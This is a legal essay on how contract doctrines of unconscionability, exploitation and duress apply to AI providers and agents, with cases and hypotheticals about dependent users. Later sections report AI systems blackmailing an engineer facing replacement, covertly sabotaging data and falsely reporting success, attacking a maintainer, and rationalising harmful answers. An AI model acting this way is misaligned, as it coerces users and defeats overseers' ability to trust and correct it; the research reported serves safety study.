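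The terms were unfair too. An arbitrator would decide three test cases and apply the results to everyone with a similar claim, including people who had not taken part and could not see the evidence. Claimants had no right to obtain documents from the company. Each side's closing argument was limited to 15,000 characters, whereas the companies' brief on appeal, which dealt only with preliminary questions, had about 110,000. Ticketmaster could appeal an order to change its conduct, but customers could not appeal if the arbitrator refused to make one.

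California law applied, and it uses a sliding scale, so the more unfair the process, the less unfair the terms need to be for a court to find the agreement unconscionable. The court refused to enforce any of the arbitration agreement. Judge VanDyke agreed with the result but would have reached it more simply, by holding that the federal statute protecting arbitration does not cover mass proceedings of this kind.

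Ticketmaster's dominance made the process worse, but it did not decide the case on its own. A year earlier, the same appeals court had upheld an order sending other ticket buyers to individual arbitration with the same companies. The companies were just as dominant then, but the arbitration was more ordinary. An AI provider's users usually have more choice than concert-goers, since rivals sell similar assistants. But they may have the same difficulty with updated terms if they must sign in to retrieve their existing records and signing in counts as agreement.

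### A fee close to a year's earnings

David Heller delivered food in Toronto through Uber's app. Before he could start, he had to click "I agree" twice on a contract of about 14 pages. It required disputes to go to mediation and then arbitration, with Amsterdam as the place of arbitration. The contract did not mention that starting the process would cost US$14,500. Heller earned between C$400 and C$600 a week for 40 to 50 hours' work. At C$1.30 to the US dollar, the fee was nearly C$19,000, or about 31 to 47 weeks of his earnings before tax and expenses. A lawyer would have cost extra.

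In *Uber Technologies Inc. v. Heller* (2020), Heller wanted to argue that Uber's drivers were employees with rights under Ontario law. Seven of the nine judges of the Supreme Court of Canada held that the arbitration clause in his contract with Uber was unconscionable, so an Ontario court could hear his claim. A comment in the Harvard Law Review, *Uber Technologies Inc. v. Heller* (2021), called the result predictable because the upfront costs of arbitration were so steep. The majority's reasoning has much broader implications than the result.

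Under the Canadian test, a contract is unconscionable if the parties had unequal bargaining power and this produced an improvident bargain, one that unduly benefits the stronger party or unduly harms the weaker. The majority gave two common examples of unequal power. In one, the weaker party depends so heavily on the other that she would accept almost any terms, like the crew of a ship in distress. In the other, only one party can really understand the contract. Heller's case was of the second kind, because nobody in his position could have guessed that a reference to international arbitration rules meant a bill for US$14,500.

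Uber proposed a stricter test that would have required Heller to show that the company knowingly took advantage of him. The majority rejected this because inadvertent exploitation leaves the weaker party just as badly off. A knowledge requirement would also protect companies that issue standard contracts to people they never meet. These include AI providers, which may send the same terms to ten million users without knowing which of them could not cope without the service.

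The majority also dealt with the defence that the weaker party gained from the deal. Almost any agreement is an improvement for someone desperate, so the court should ask whether the stronger party was unduly enriched, for instance by charging far more than the usual market price.

Justice Brown agreed that the clause was invalid, but only because it denied Heller access to justice. He thought his colleagues had vastly expanded unconscionability without setting its limits. The criticism has some force, because most consumer dealings involve an unsophisticated person clicking through a standard contract, which leaves judges to rely mainly on their sense of which bargains are improvident. But Brown's narrower ground would help only people whose contract keeps them out of court, not a user who complains about what she gave away. Justice Côté dissented and would have sent Heller to arbitration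 if Uber advanced the fees.

### Special disadvantage in Australia

Australian courts traditionally require more. In *Commercial Bank of Australia v Amadio* (1983), a couple in their seventies guaranteed the debts of their son's building company and mortgaged property to the bank as security. The Federal Court of Australia's *Unconscionability* describes them as Italian immigrants with limited English and little formal schooling. The bank's manager brought the document to their home and, according to Australian Contract Law's *Commercial Bank of Australia v Amadio*, did not explain it. They thought their liability was limited to $50,000, but it was unlimited.

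They also thought their son's business was prosperous. Fitzroy Legal Service's *The Law Handbook 2024* (2024) explains that the bank had helped the business look solvent by choosing which of its cheques to honour. The High Court of Australia set the guarantee aside.

Under *Amadio*, the weaker party must have a special disadvantage that seriously affects her ability to judge her own interests. The stronger party must have known about the disadvantage, or had enough information that it should have known, and must have taken advantage of it. Having less bargaining power is not enough. In *ACCC v Berbatis* (2003), the High Court of Australia quoted a statement to Parliament that in most commercial dealings neither party would have such a disadvantage. The tenants in that case ran a fish and chip shop and needed a new lease to sell the business. Their landlord would grant one only if they dropped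 their legal claims against it. The tenants lost because they understood their position and merely had little bargaining power. If the translator gave up her $4,000 claim to keep her account, she would lose in Australia for the same reason.

| Country | Weakness required | Terms required | Must the stronger party know of the weakness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No meaningful choice, because of pressure or surprise | Unreasonably one-sided | No, but knowledge helps the claim |
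| Canada | Inability to protect one's interests adequately | Unduly good for one side or bad for the other | No |
| Australia, under *Amadio* | Special disadvantage that seriously affects judgement | None in particular, but bad terms are evidence | Yes, or it should have known |

Bigwood, Ridge and Paterson ask whether the *Amadio* principle is still fit for purpose after forty years, and point out that the judges never spelled out its moral foundations. Since *Amadio*, Australian statutes have added a broader ban on unconscionable conduct in trade. Regulators can use the ban to challenge a company's whole way of doing business without identifying a customer it harmed.

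### The shopkeeper who held the cards

The hardest case under that ban is the High Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Kobelt* (2019). Lindsay Kobelt ran a general store in Mintabie, a remote settlement in South Australia. Almost all his customers were Anangu, Aboriginal people who mostly lived in two communities more than 100 kilometres away by road. Most were poor, and many could not read. Kobelt sold them food, fuel and old cars on "book-up", a form of credit. In return, each customer gave him the bank card and PIN for the account that received their wages or benefits, and he generally kept the card until they cleared the debt.

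On payday, often between midnight and one in the morning, Kobelt or his son emptied the account before the customer could get to the money. At least half went towards the debt. The customer could spend the rest, but Kobelt decided how much and when. He usually released $100 to $200 at a time, and people who owed a lot could generally buy milk, bread and meat but not sweets. He once let a customer buy a bus ticket to Adelaide, then refused to release money for a ticket home.

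Australia's financial regulator sued him. The trial judge found the system unconscionable and imposed a penalty of $100,000, but an appeal court reversed that finding. The High Court upheld the reversal by four votes to three.

The majority gave weight to the customers' own views. The customers understood the basic arrangement and mostly approved of it. It got them cars, which they needed for hunting, visiting relatives and attending funerals, and could not otherwise have financed. Money that Kobelt was holding lasted until the next payday, and relatives with a customary right to share a person's cash could not demand it. Customers could escape by cancelling the card or having their wages paid elsewhere. Some did, and Kobelt almost never pursued them. Justice Gageler thought that discounting their choice would deny Anangu people the respect they were due. Justice Keane accepted that the system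 made them easier to exploit, but found no proof that Kobelt had used it to extract money from them.

Justices Nettle and Gordon, in dissent, replied that a willing customer can still be a victim, because a court must ask how the willingness came about. They did not think the terms were justified just because getting a car this way was "better than nothing". Kobelt could have protected himself without taking every dollar, and he gave non-Indigenous customers short-term credit without holding their cards. The system also created a new dependence, since customers with empty accounts had to ask him for groceries.

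An AI agent with access to someone's bank account could put its provider in a similar position. Suppose the agent pays the provider's subscription first and then releases a weekly allowance to a disabled man, who likes the arrangement because he used to run out of money. The majority's reasoning would protect the provider if the man understood the arrangement, could end it easily and was not paying more because of it. An "off" switch would be important evidence, but less so if using it also stopped his medicines from arriving.

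### When both sides gain

The disagreement about Kobelt is a legal version of an old philosophical problem. He could lawfully have refused his customers all credit, which would have left many of them without a car. If refusing would have been permissible, it is hard to see how he could wrong them by offering something they preferred.

In *The Port Caledonia and the Anna* (1903), two ships were in danger of collision, and the master of a tug offered help on the terms "£1,000 or no rope". One ship's master agreed. Paying £1,000 was far better than losing a ship, but the court refused to enforce the price and awarded £200.

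Alan Wertheimer argued in *Exploitation* (1996) that a deal can take unfair advantage of someone even if she consents and ends up better off, because the gains may be divided unfairly. He measured fairness by the price that informed people would reach in a competitive market, where nobody could profit from the other's special need. If several tugs had competed for the work, the price would have been nearer £200, so the ship's owner benefited from the rescue but was overcharged by about £800.

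This gives a workable result for AI services. If a provider charges everyone $50 because the assistant costs that much to run, it is probably not exploiting the translator. If it charges new customers $20 but charges her $50 because it knows she can't take her notes with her, it is profiting from her special need, even though she is still better off staying.

Wertheimer's baseline, the competitive price, is not always fair. When many employers compete for workers who have almost nothing, wages can settle at a level that barely keeps the workers alive. The competitive price can also be impossible to know. Kobelt usually added about $1,000 to the price of a car bought on credit. On a $4,000 car paid off over a year, that amounts to 43.4% interest, when banks charged about 15% for an unsecured personal loan. But banks would rarely have lent to his customers, and the regulator did not prove that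 anyone else would have given them cheaper credit.

The main reply to Wertheimer is the *nonworseness claim*, which he named himself. It holds that making a deal that benefits a consenting person cannot be worse than refusing to deal with her at all. The philosopher Matt Zwolinski has used it to defend people who sell generators at high prices after a hurricane, arguing that they do more for the victims than people who stay at home, whom nobody blames.

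One can resist the claim by denying that a right to do nothing includes a right to do anything better than nothing. Joe Horton imagines two children trapped in a collapsing building. You would lose both arms saving them, so you may stay outside. But if you go in, you may not save one child and leave the other when you could save both without further injury. Similarly, the tug's captain might be free to sail past, but not to rescue the ship on unfair terms.

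The comparison is imperfect, because a lower price costs the seller something. If a generator seller would stay at home unless he could charge triple, forcing him to charge less helps nobody. Horton's point is much more convincing when the seller would have gone ahead at the fair price anyway. The translator's provider served her for $20 a month for two years, presumably at a profit, so it would probably rather keep her at that price than lose her. Striking down the increase would therefore probably not deprive her of the assistant. Nobody knows whether Kobelt would have kept selling cars on credit if he could not hold his customers' cards.

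Other philosophers disagree with Wertheimer about what makes a bargain exploitative. Nicholas Vrousalis argues that exploitation is using power over a vulnerable person to enrich oneself, so a fair price does not cure it. His view is closer to the concerns of the dissenters in *Kobelt*, who objected to the credit charge but also to one man deciding whether an adult could buy sweets. A difficulty for this view is that people sometimes want someone else to control their money, as several of Kobelt's customers apparently did. It then matters whether they can take back control. The majority thought a customer could do so by cancelling her card with a telephone call, but the trial judge had pointed out that she would be breaking her word to the man who sold her food.

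### Laws that name dependence

French and Italian law both refer to dependence directly, so a claimant does not have to describe it as a defect in her judgement. Article 1143 of the French Civil Code, in force since 2016, treats abuse of dependence as a form of duress. A claimant can have a contract annulled if the other party abused her dependence on him to obtain a commitment she would not otherwise have made, and gained a "manifestly excessive" advantage from it.

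Before the reform, French courts were cautious about dependence. An employee of the publisher Larousse had signed over her rights in a dictionary, and later said she did so because she feared for her job. In 2002, France's highest civil court overturned a ruling in her favour. It held that being an employee was not enough without proof that she was personally at risk of dismissal and that the company had exploited her fear. Article 1143 still requires abuse as well as dependence, but it does not say that the dependence must be economic. The lonely man could argue that he depends emotionally on a companion that only one company can supply. His claim would probably still fail, because $25 a month is not the manifestly excessive advantage that the article also requires.

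An Italian law of 1998 prohibits a firm from abusing another firm's economic dependence and makes the resulting terms void. To decide whether a firm is dependent, a court considers whether the firm could really find a satisfactory alternative. Since 2022, Italian courts have had to presume dependence when a firm uses a digital platform's intermediation services and the platform plays a decisive role in reaching customers or suppliers, including through its network effects or its data. The platform can rebut the presumption. The law also gives examples of abuse, such as unjustified one-sided demands and practices that hinder a firm from using another provider.

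This presumption moves the burden of proof from the small shop, which does not know how many of its customers would find it some other way, to the platform, which may. The rule could matter a great deal if personal agents start to decide where people shop. If a bakery got 70% of its orders through one company's agents and the company doubled its commission, the bakery would not have to prove that it had no alternative. The translator's position is less certain, because her assistant helps her do her work but does not bring her clients, so it may not be an intermediation service.

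### The EU's ban on manipulative and exploitative AI

The EU's AI Act addresses exploitation by regulating the technology. Article 5 has applied since February 2025, and a company that breaches it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Two of the article's prohibitions concern pressure on individuals.

Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The system need not deceive anyone,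 but it must materially distort behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

Neither prohibition requires an intention to distort behaviour, because the effect is enough. This makes the Act closer to the Canadian test than to the Australian one, but it is narrower in that the vulnerabilities listed in (b) do not include dependence on the service. The translator is not old, disabled or poor, and losing two years of notes does not obviously put her in a "specific social or economic situation". The disabled man has a much better case. Loneliness might count as a social situation, but the Act does not list it.

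The requirement of significant harm excludes most single purchases. But the Act's preamble covers harm to financial interests and harm that accumulates over time, so a companion that persuaded isolated people to spend a fifth of their income on virtual gifts could breach the Act. Under the preamble, ordinary lawful advertising is not in itself a harmful manipulative practice. The midnight upgrade would probably be permitted if it happened once.

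### Terms that trade access for data

Suppose the translator's provider announces that anyone who uses the assistant after 1 June agrees to let the company train its models on their correspondence, including everything already stored. She can leave, but she must sign in to download her notes, and signing in counts as use.

An American court would have good reasons to find the process unfair. The new terms apply retroactively to two years of letters, and she accepts them by returning for something she already has, much as Ticketmaster's customers did. The provider could answer that it has competitors and gave her notice, but its case would be far stronger if she could download the notes without accepting the new terms.

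The fairness of the terms depends on what the provider gives in return. Many people are content to let a company learn from their questions in exchange for a free assistant. A permanent licence to use clients' confidential letters is harder to defend when she already pays $20 a month. If a court found the clause unconscionable, section 208 would let it strike out the training licence and leave the subscription in place, without having to decide what her letters were worth.

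That remedy works best before training starts. Afterwards, the provider can delete its copies of the letters, but it cannot easily remove what the model has learned from them. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission made a photo company called Everalbum delete the facial recognition models it had built with users' pictures. A judge hearing one customer's contract claim probably would not go that far.

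In Canada, the result could depend on why she agreed. If she did not understand the clause, the court would ask whether it defeated her reasonable expectations, and a paying customer probably expects her letters to stay private. If she understood it but agreed only because she could not manage without the assistant, the court would focus on whether the provider was unduly enriched. That test was designed for a single bargain and does not measure well a gain that comes from millions of users. She would do better to argue that the clause unduly harms her, since she could lose clients if their secrets came out.

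She would have the weakest case under *Amadio* because she is an educated professional who can read the announcement and judge what she stands to lose. An Australian regulator might do better with the statutory ban, under which courts consider whether a supplier imposed conditions it did not reasonably need and whether it could change the contract on its own. But after *Kobelt*, the provider would point to all the users who understood the trade and liked it.

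The *Amadio* test would fit the disabled man much better, if he needs help to understand official letters and his agent asks him to share his medical records. The Amadios' bank manager could see that they were elderly. Here the agent has read the man's letters, explained them to him and stored a note that he finds them difficult. The provider's employees may never have looked at that note, so the man would have to show that what the agent recorded counts as something the provider knew, or should have known.

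## Whose pressure it is when an AI system applies it

The disabled man's agent has stored a note that he finds official letters difficult. If a clerk had written that note, the clerk's employer would probably count as knowing its contents, because the law generally attributes to a company what its staff learn in their work. An AI system is neither an employee nor a legal person, so it cannot own money, make a contract for itself or defend a lawsuit. When it puts pressure on someone, a court has to find a person or company to hold responsible.

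Many of the tests do not depend on what anyone knew, but a state of mind matters under Lord Burrows's bad-faith test and the Australian rule in *Amadio*. A court may therefore have to attribute the message, the knowledge behind it, or both. Attributing the message is much easier than attributing the knowledge.

### The provider's tool or its agent

In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), a driver took a ticket from an automatic machine at a car park, and the English Court of Appeal treated the machine's offer as the owner's. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website wrongly told a grieving customer he could claim a reduced fare after his trip. The airline suggested the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate him. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents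 Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) cites a Connecticut statute under which electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing.

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's summary of the law on acting for others, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. On this approach, the provider of the translator's AI system cannot disown the message that her notes will disappear tonight. If a human salesman lies to a customer, the law can attribute to his employer both the lie and his knowledge that it was a lie. But an instrument has no knowledge to attribute, so the provider would answer for a false message that nobody knew to be false.

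Treating the assistant as an agent could fill this gap, because the law normally attributes an agent's knowledge to the principal, the person it acts for. But the rule has an exception for agents who act against their principal, and AI agents sometimes do. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment it was running, secretly replaced the data with zeros, and reported that the run had succeeded. The model covertly did something of this kind in 11 of 20 runs. A company could argue that it should not be treated as knowing what its agent knew when the agent was deceiving it. That argument would be weak against the translator, because the American exception does not protect a principal who knowingly keeps the benefit of what the agent did.

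It can also be unclear whose tool the system is. The car's owner told his agent to get a good price, but another company built the agent and runs it. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, who observes that corporations, Hindu idols and other nonhuman legal persons have always acted through human officeholders whom the law could find, question and replace. An AI agent sometimes acts with no identifiable human in that position. This is a serious problem for someone who wants to punish the wrongdoer, but less serious for someone who, like the car's buyer, wants to escape a contract and knows who is demanding payment.

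### Intent without a mind

Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* that the law has never treated intent simply as a fact about what someone was thinking. Courts use it to decide which promises to enforce, whom to blame and who should bear a risk. In *Lucy v Zehmer* (1954), a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court held him to it because his words and conduct had reasonably seemed serious. Courts also convict companies of crimes that require intent, although companies have no minds.

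A judge who accepted this could treat the assistant's message to the translator as intentional for the purposes of duress and attribute it to the provider, without deciding whether the assistant "really" meant to frighten her. According to a summary by the law firm Jones Walker, Gervais and Nay separate an AI system's legal status from the attribution of its conduct, so the law can hold people responsible for what a system does without making it a legal person.

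Intent matters for different reasons in different doctrines. In *Lucy v Zehmer*, the court ignored the seller's private thoughts, which protected a buyer who had relied on outward signs. Lord Burrows's test uses bad faith to distinguish a company that honestly disputes a debt from one that knows it owes the money. Suppose the translator asks for the $4,000 that her agent wrongly paid out. The assistant handling her complaint has a log showing that the approval step failed, but it tells her that the provider owes nothing and asks for a waiver. One judge might say that the provider cannot claim an honest belief when the system making its demand had a log that disproved it. Another might say that the test is aimed at dishonest people, and that no one here was dishonest. *The Phantom Agent* explains why a court could reject the second view, but it does not establish that the court must adopt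 the first.

Ayres and Balkin propose that, instead of looking for a mental state, the law presume an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. They would hold the people who design and use the program to objective standards such as reasonable care. They argue that the law asks what a defendant actually thought mainly to protect human liberty. For example, people would be afraid to criticise politicians if every honest mistake could get them sued. But an AI program has no liberty to protect and does not become afraid. They also argue that replacing a human agent with an AI one should not lower anyone's duty of care.

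Their own examples are defamation and copyright, but the proposal extends fairly naturally to duress. Anyone could foresee that a false warning about two years of work would frighten the translator into paying. Other cases would be harder. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article about American negligence law, predicts that developers will plead that they could not have foreseen the particular way their system caused harm. It argues that this plea should not excuse them, but a judge might accept it. Marks objects that Ayres and Balkin assume some AI systems perform a fiduciary's job without explaining how to tell which ones do.

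An objective standard would also treat companies that use AI more strictly than companies that use people. A manager who honestly but foolishly believes that the provider owes nothing is not in bad faith under Lord Burrows's test, but if an AI assistant makes the same mistake, the provider would fail a test of reasonableness. This seems acceptable, because a provider that wants to rely on a human's honest belief can have a human review disputed claims.

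### What the programmer knew

The Singapore Court of Appeal looked to a human's state of mind in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a case about automated cryptocurrency trading. B2C2's programmer had set a fallback price for its program to use when market data ran short. After a fault at Quoine's exchange, the exchange's software automatically traded with B2C2 on behalf of some customers at that price, which was about 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. It argued that the customers had been mistaken about the price and that B2C2 had known this.

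The majority in Quoine v B2C2 held that when a program only does what its code dictates, a court should look at what the programmer knew between writing the program and the making of the contract. B2C2's programmer had not expected anyone to trade at the fallback price by mistake, so Quoine lost. Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened.

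The majority's reasoning does not fit a language model well. B2C2's programmer had at least chosen the number, but nobody chose the sentence that frightened the translator. If only a programmer's knowledge counts, the provider will nearly always look innocent. However, the majority considers knowledge over a long period, which could help the translator. If an engineer read complaints in May about invented deletion warnings and left the assistant running, his knowledge would count against the provider when she paid in June.

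### What the company's systems were for

The Australian law professor Elise Bant argues that a company shows what it intends and knows through its policies, procedures and habits, so a court does not have to find one guilty manager. In *Productivity Partners v ACCC* (2024), Justice Edelman of the High Court of Australia drew on her work. A college had used recruiters to sign students up for courses that left them in debt to the government. It knew that some recruiters behaved badly, and had protected students with checks such as a telephone call to confirm that they wanted to enrol. When enrolments fell, it removed two of these checks, and its income rose. The court upheld a finding that the college had acted unconscionably.

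This approach suits AI services better than a search for the programmer. Suppose the provider tells its assistant to increase subscriptions, lets software choose whichever messages sell best, and has nobody check whether they are true. Perhaps no employee knows of the deletion warning, but the provider designed a process that would find such messages and keep them. The approach also helps with the disabled man's note. If the provider built the agent to record users' difficulties and use those records in its requests to them, the provider knows about his difficulty in every way that affects him. If it stored the note only to help him with letters, and kept it out of any process for selling or obtaining consent, it has a much stronger defence.

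A single strange message is harder to explain as part of a system. The college's case was also brought under Australia's statutory ban on unconscionable conduct, by a regulator with access to the college's records. A translator suing over $30 a month would first have to obtain the provider's sales targets and test results to show what its system was for.

### Pressure that benefits someone who did not know of it

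The car's owner never saw the hint about the buyer's employer. When a third party applies the duress, section 175(2) of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* lets the victim escape the contract unless the other party, in good faith and without reason to know of the duress, gave value or materially relied on the deal.

Suppose the buyer pays a $500 deposit on Monday and is due to collect the car on Friday. If the owner hands over the car without knowing about the hint, he has given value and the rule protects him. If the buyer tells him about it on Wednesday, handing over the car anyway does not improve his position. He might still argue that he relied on the deal by turning away another buyer on Tuesday.

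A person has "reason to know" what a sensible person would infer from the facts he has, but the standard does not oblige him to investigate. If the owner's app showed him that the buyer agreed after a message about her job, he had reason to know that something was wrong. The case is harder if that information was only in a transcript he could have opened but did not.

The better view is that the owner should not be able to use this rule, because his own agent is not a third party. If he had sent his nephew to negotiate, the nephew's threats would count as his, and his good faith would not stop the buyer from undoing the sale. A different rule for software would reward people for using aggressive agents and never reading what the agents write. The result is not harsh, because the owner returns the deposit, keeps his car, and loses only a bargain that he probably would not have had without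 the threat.

The rule matters more when the agent works for someone other than the seller. Suppose a woman's shopping agent pressures her into buying a sofa, and the shop delivers it without knowing about the conversation. The shop has given value in good faith. But if it pays the agent's provider a fee for each completed sale, as Meta plans to charge businesses, it begins to resemble the investors in *Russo v Miller*, who had paid the neighbours a finder's fee. The shop could reply that it is one of thousands and cannot see what agents tell their users. An English court would consider whether the shop had notice of the pressure. In *Etridge*, a bank that had reason to suspect a husband's influence could lose its mortgage unless it had taken reasonable steps to make sure his wife understood what she was signing.

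### The blackmail experiments of 2025

All these routes assume that an AI system might pressure someone when nobody told it to. The best-known evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4, then its flagship model, access to a fictional company's email. The messages revealed that an engineer was about to replace the model and was having an affair. According to Nolan's *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate when their goals* (2025), the researchers left the model only two real options, to accept being replaced or to blackmail the engineer.

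Anthropic then tested 16 models from several companies in similar scenarios. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the engineer in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The researchers wrote that the models had not done this by accident but "calculated it as the optimal path". A court that took a functional view of intent would need little more than that to find intent.

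The percentages do not measure how often AI systems blackmail people in ordinary use. The researchers deliberately removed the alternatives, and they noted that real situations usually offer more. The model's goal was to avoid replacement, not to obtain a signature, so there would have been no contract to set aside. But in the experiment, an agent with a goal and access to email found a person's secret and used it. This is relevant to contract law because the agent selling the car also has a goal and, in many cases, access to email.

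### What newer models do

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the test. A longer version, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), traces the earlier blackmail mainly to a gap in training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations, and almost none involved a model that could act by using tools.

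The researchers trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining similar temptations, but its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included reasoning about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised a *user* with an ethical problem, worked just as well and seemed to carry over better to other situations.

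A perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 on scenarios like those in the test. It did not train later models on them, but those models' training data may have included accounts of the famous experiment. Kutasov and colleagues used older models in their own research partly because the training data for those models could not have included such accounts. The results also cover only Claude.

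Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. They found no blackmail, either in the original model or after training it to follow a short constitution, or list of rules. Their test omitted some lines that had urged the model to pursue its goals, so the result is not directly comparable with the 2025 rates. When they then rewarded the models for breaking the rules, harmful actions became more common, but that measure includes leaking documents, so the increase does not show that the models began to blackmail.

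Threats can also appear as a side effect of training on something else. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) searched for sets of about 150 ordinary-looking questions and answers that would change how a small model behaved elsewhere. One of their eight target behaviours was threatening the user, which they defined to include using the user's files or reliance on the model as leverage, and making veiled remarks about what a shame it would be if something were lost.

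The researchers tested for threats with 96 messages. Some were as harmless as a request for a banana bread recipe. In others, the user was about to delete the app and wanted to export some notes first, or mentioned that the assistant was their main company in the evenings. The original model never threatened anyone. After training on one of the data sets, it sometimes did, although the rates were often modest and some effects disappeared when they repeated the training.

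Ye and colleagues searched for such data deliberately, so the study does not show that providers create threatening assistants by accident. It does show that a programmer might not be able to tell from the data how a model will behave. When 21 machine-learning researchers read some of the data sets and guessed their effects on a model, they were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. But a provider does not have to predict the effect from the data, because it can send the finished model the 96 messages and read the replies. A court applying a standard of reasonable care could ask whether the provider ran a similar test before release.

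A few cases have occurred outside the laboratory. Lynch and colleagues mention an agent that had offered a change to matplotlib, a free program for drawing charts. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reconsider. In July 2026, in a test that the UK AI Security Institute ran with cyber safeguards off, Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into another real project. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that the agent invented online identities to press the maintainer, who refused. The institute urged caution in interpreting the incident because its test design had encouraged the behaviour, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*.

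### Rules that providers write for persuasion

Anthropic and OpenAI publish rules about how their models may influence people. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, allows persuasion by evidence, argument, and accurate, relevant appeals to emotion or self-interest, but rules out techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses. Businesses that build products on Claude can restrict what it does, but they may not have it use false urgency, emotional exploitation or threats against their own users. The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec prohibits its models from steering users by manipulation or by concealing relevant facts, and from adopting selling more of OpenAI's services as a goal of their own. According to Lynch and colleagues, Google has published nothing comparable for Gemini.

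One could argue that a company that writes such rules controls what its models say and should answer for it. In one of Anthropic's experiments, training on documents about the constitution, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, which is some evidence of control, though incomplete control.

Khursheed and colleagues found a more troubling limit when they rewarded models for answering harmful requests disguised as maths problems. Halfway through training, the models that had learned the constitution gave harmful answers to 60% of these requests, compared with 82% for the model that had not. By the end, the rates were about the same. In 92% of their harmful answers, the models still referred to their rules but first reasoned that they did not apply, in one case because a shiv was "just a small weapon".

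A company can be responsible for acts it does not completely control. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus* (1862), a bus company had given its drivers printed instructions not to race or obstruct other buses. One driver did so anyway and damaged a rival's bus. The company was liable because he was doing its work, though in a way it had forbidden. That was a claim for damages, but the reasoning fits contracts at least as well. A provider that collects $50 because of a false warning from its AI system should not be able to keep the money by pointing to its own rule against false warnings.

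The provider is liable because it put the assistant in front of the translator and is claiming her money. If its rules were the reason for liability, a provider could protect itself by publishing none. The rules are still useful as evidence. A company that has forbidden false urgency can hardly say that it never foresaw it. A user who knows that an assistant is not supposed to sell for its maker also has more reason to trust its advice about which plan to buy, which would help her prove undue influence.

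Where the rules and the rewards conflict, a judge should give more weight to the rewards. For example, a provider might publish a rule against pressure but train its assistant to maximise upgrades. Under Bant's approach, the training would be better evidence of what the company wanted, and the experiment with the maths problems suggests that the training also better predicts what the assistant will do.

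The company that writes the rules for a model may not be the one that sells the service. The lonely man's companion could run on a large developer's model, under a name and personality chosen by a small app company. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one of their tests when they gave it a different name, so a developer's training may protect users less once another company has given the model a new character. The app company also decided when the companion would mention the $40 plan, and it receives the subscription money. His claim to undo the upgrade is therefore against the app company, regardless of what the developer wrote in its constitution.

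## One dispute taken through every test

In an invented dispute in England, a self-employed bookkeeper has paid £20 a month for two years for an AI assistant that holds her clients' records. Eleven days before a tax deadline, the assistant passes on a demand from its provider. She must agree to pay £120 a month for a year and give up her claim to a £900 refund, or she will lose access in three days. Exporting the records takes ten days. She agrees to the terms.

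She pays monthly, and her contract lets the provider raise the price or close her account on three days' notice. The records remain hers under the contract, but it sets no minimum time for collecting them. New customers still pay £20. The refund is for usage the provider charged her for by mistake, and its billing staff know it owes her the money.

Agreeing would cost her £2,100, which is an extra £100 a month for twelve months plus the refund. Refusing would cost her £9,000 in lost work, because she cannot finish her clients' tax returns without the records. In Feinberg's terms, the coercive pressure is £9,000 − £2,100 = £6,900, and the coercive burden is £9,000 + £2,100 = £11,100.

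A real organisation described a similar demand in 2025. Hack Club, a non-profit that runs programming communities for young people, accused the messaging service Slack of demanding $50,000 within a week and $200,000 a year after that. heise online's *Slack puts pressure on non-profit Hack Club* reports that the group had been paying $5,000 a year. Hack Club said that if it refused, Slack would shut down its workspace and delete all its messages.

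### Whether the demand is a threat

Suppose that moving to a rival would cost the bookkeeper £500 if she could take her records with her. The table measures her costs from three possible baselines:

| Baseline | Cost of agreeing | Cost of refusing | Coercive burden | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant continues at £20 | £2,100 | £9,000 | £11,100 | Threat |
| She leaves with her records | £1,600 | £8,500 | £10,100 | Threat |
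| The provider stops dealing with her today | −£6,900 | £0 | −£6,900 | Offer |

The pressure is £6,900 whichever baseline we choose. Nozick would compare the demand with the assistant continuing at £20, because she expected that and prefers it. Frankfurt could call the demand an offer, because she would lose the £9,000 anyway if the provider disappeared this morning.

If the baseline is what she has a right to, the answer depends on the records. She has no right to the assistant at £20 beyond the three days' notice. But owning the records is of little use to her if the provider can lock her out a week before its own software could finish exporting them, so a judge could reasonably hold that she was entitled to leave with them. The provider would reply that she could have exported them at any time in the past two years. A bookkeeper probably should keep backups, but her failure to do so does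 not give the provider a right to her records.

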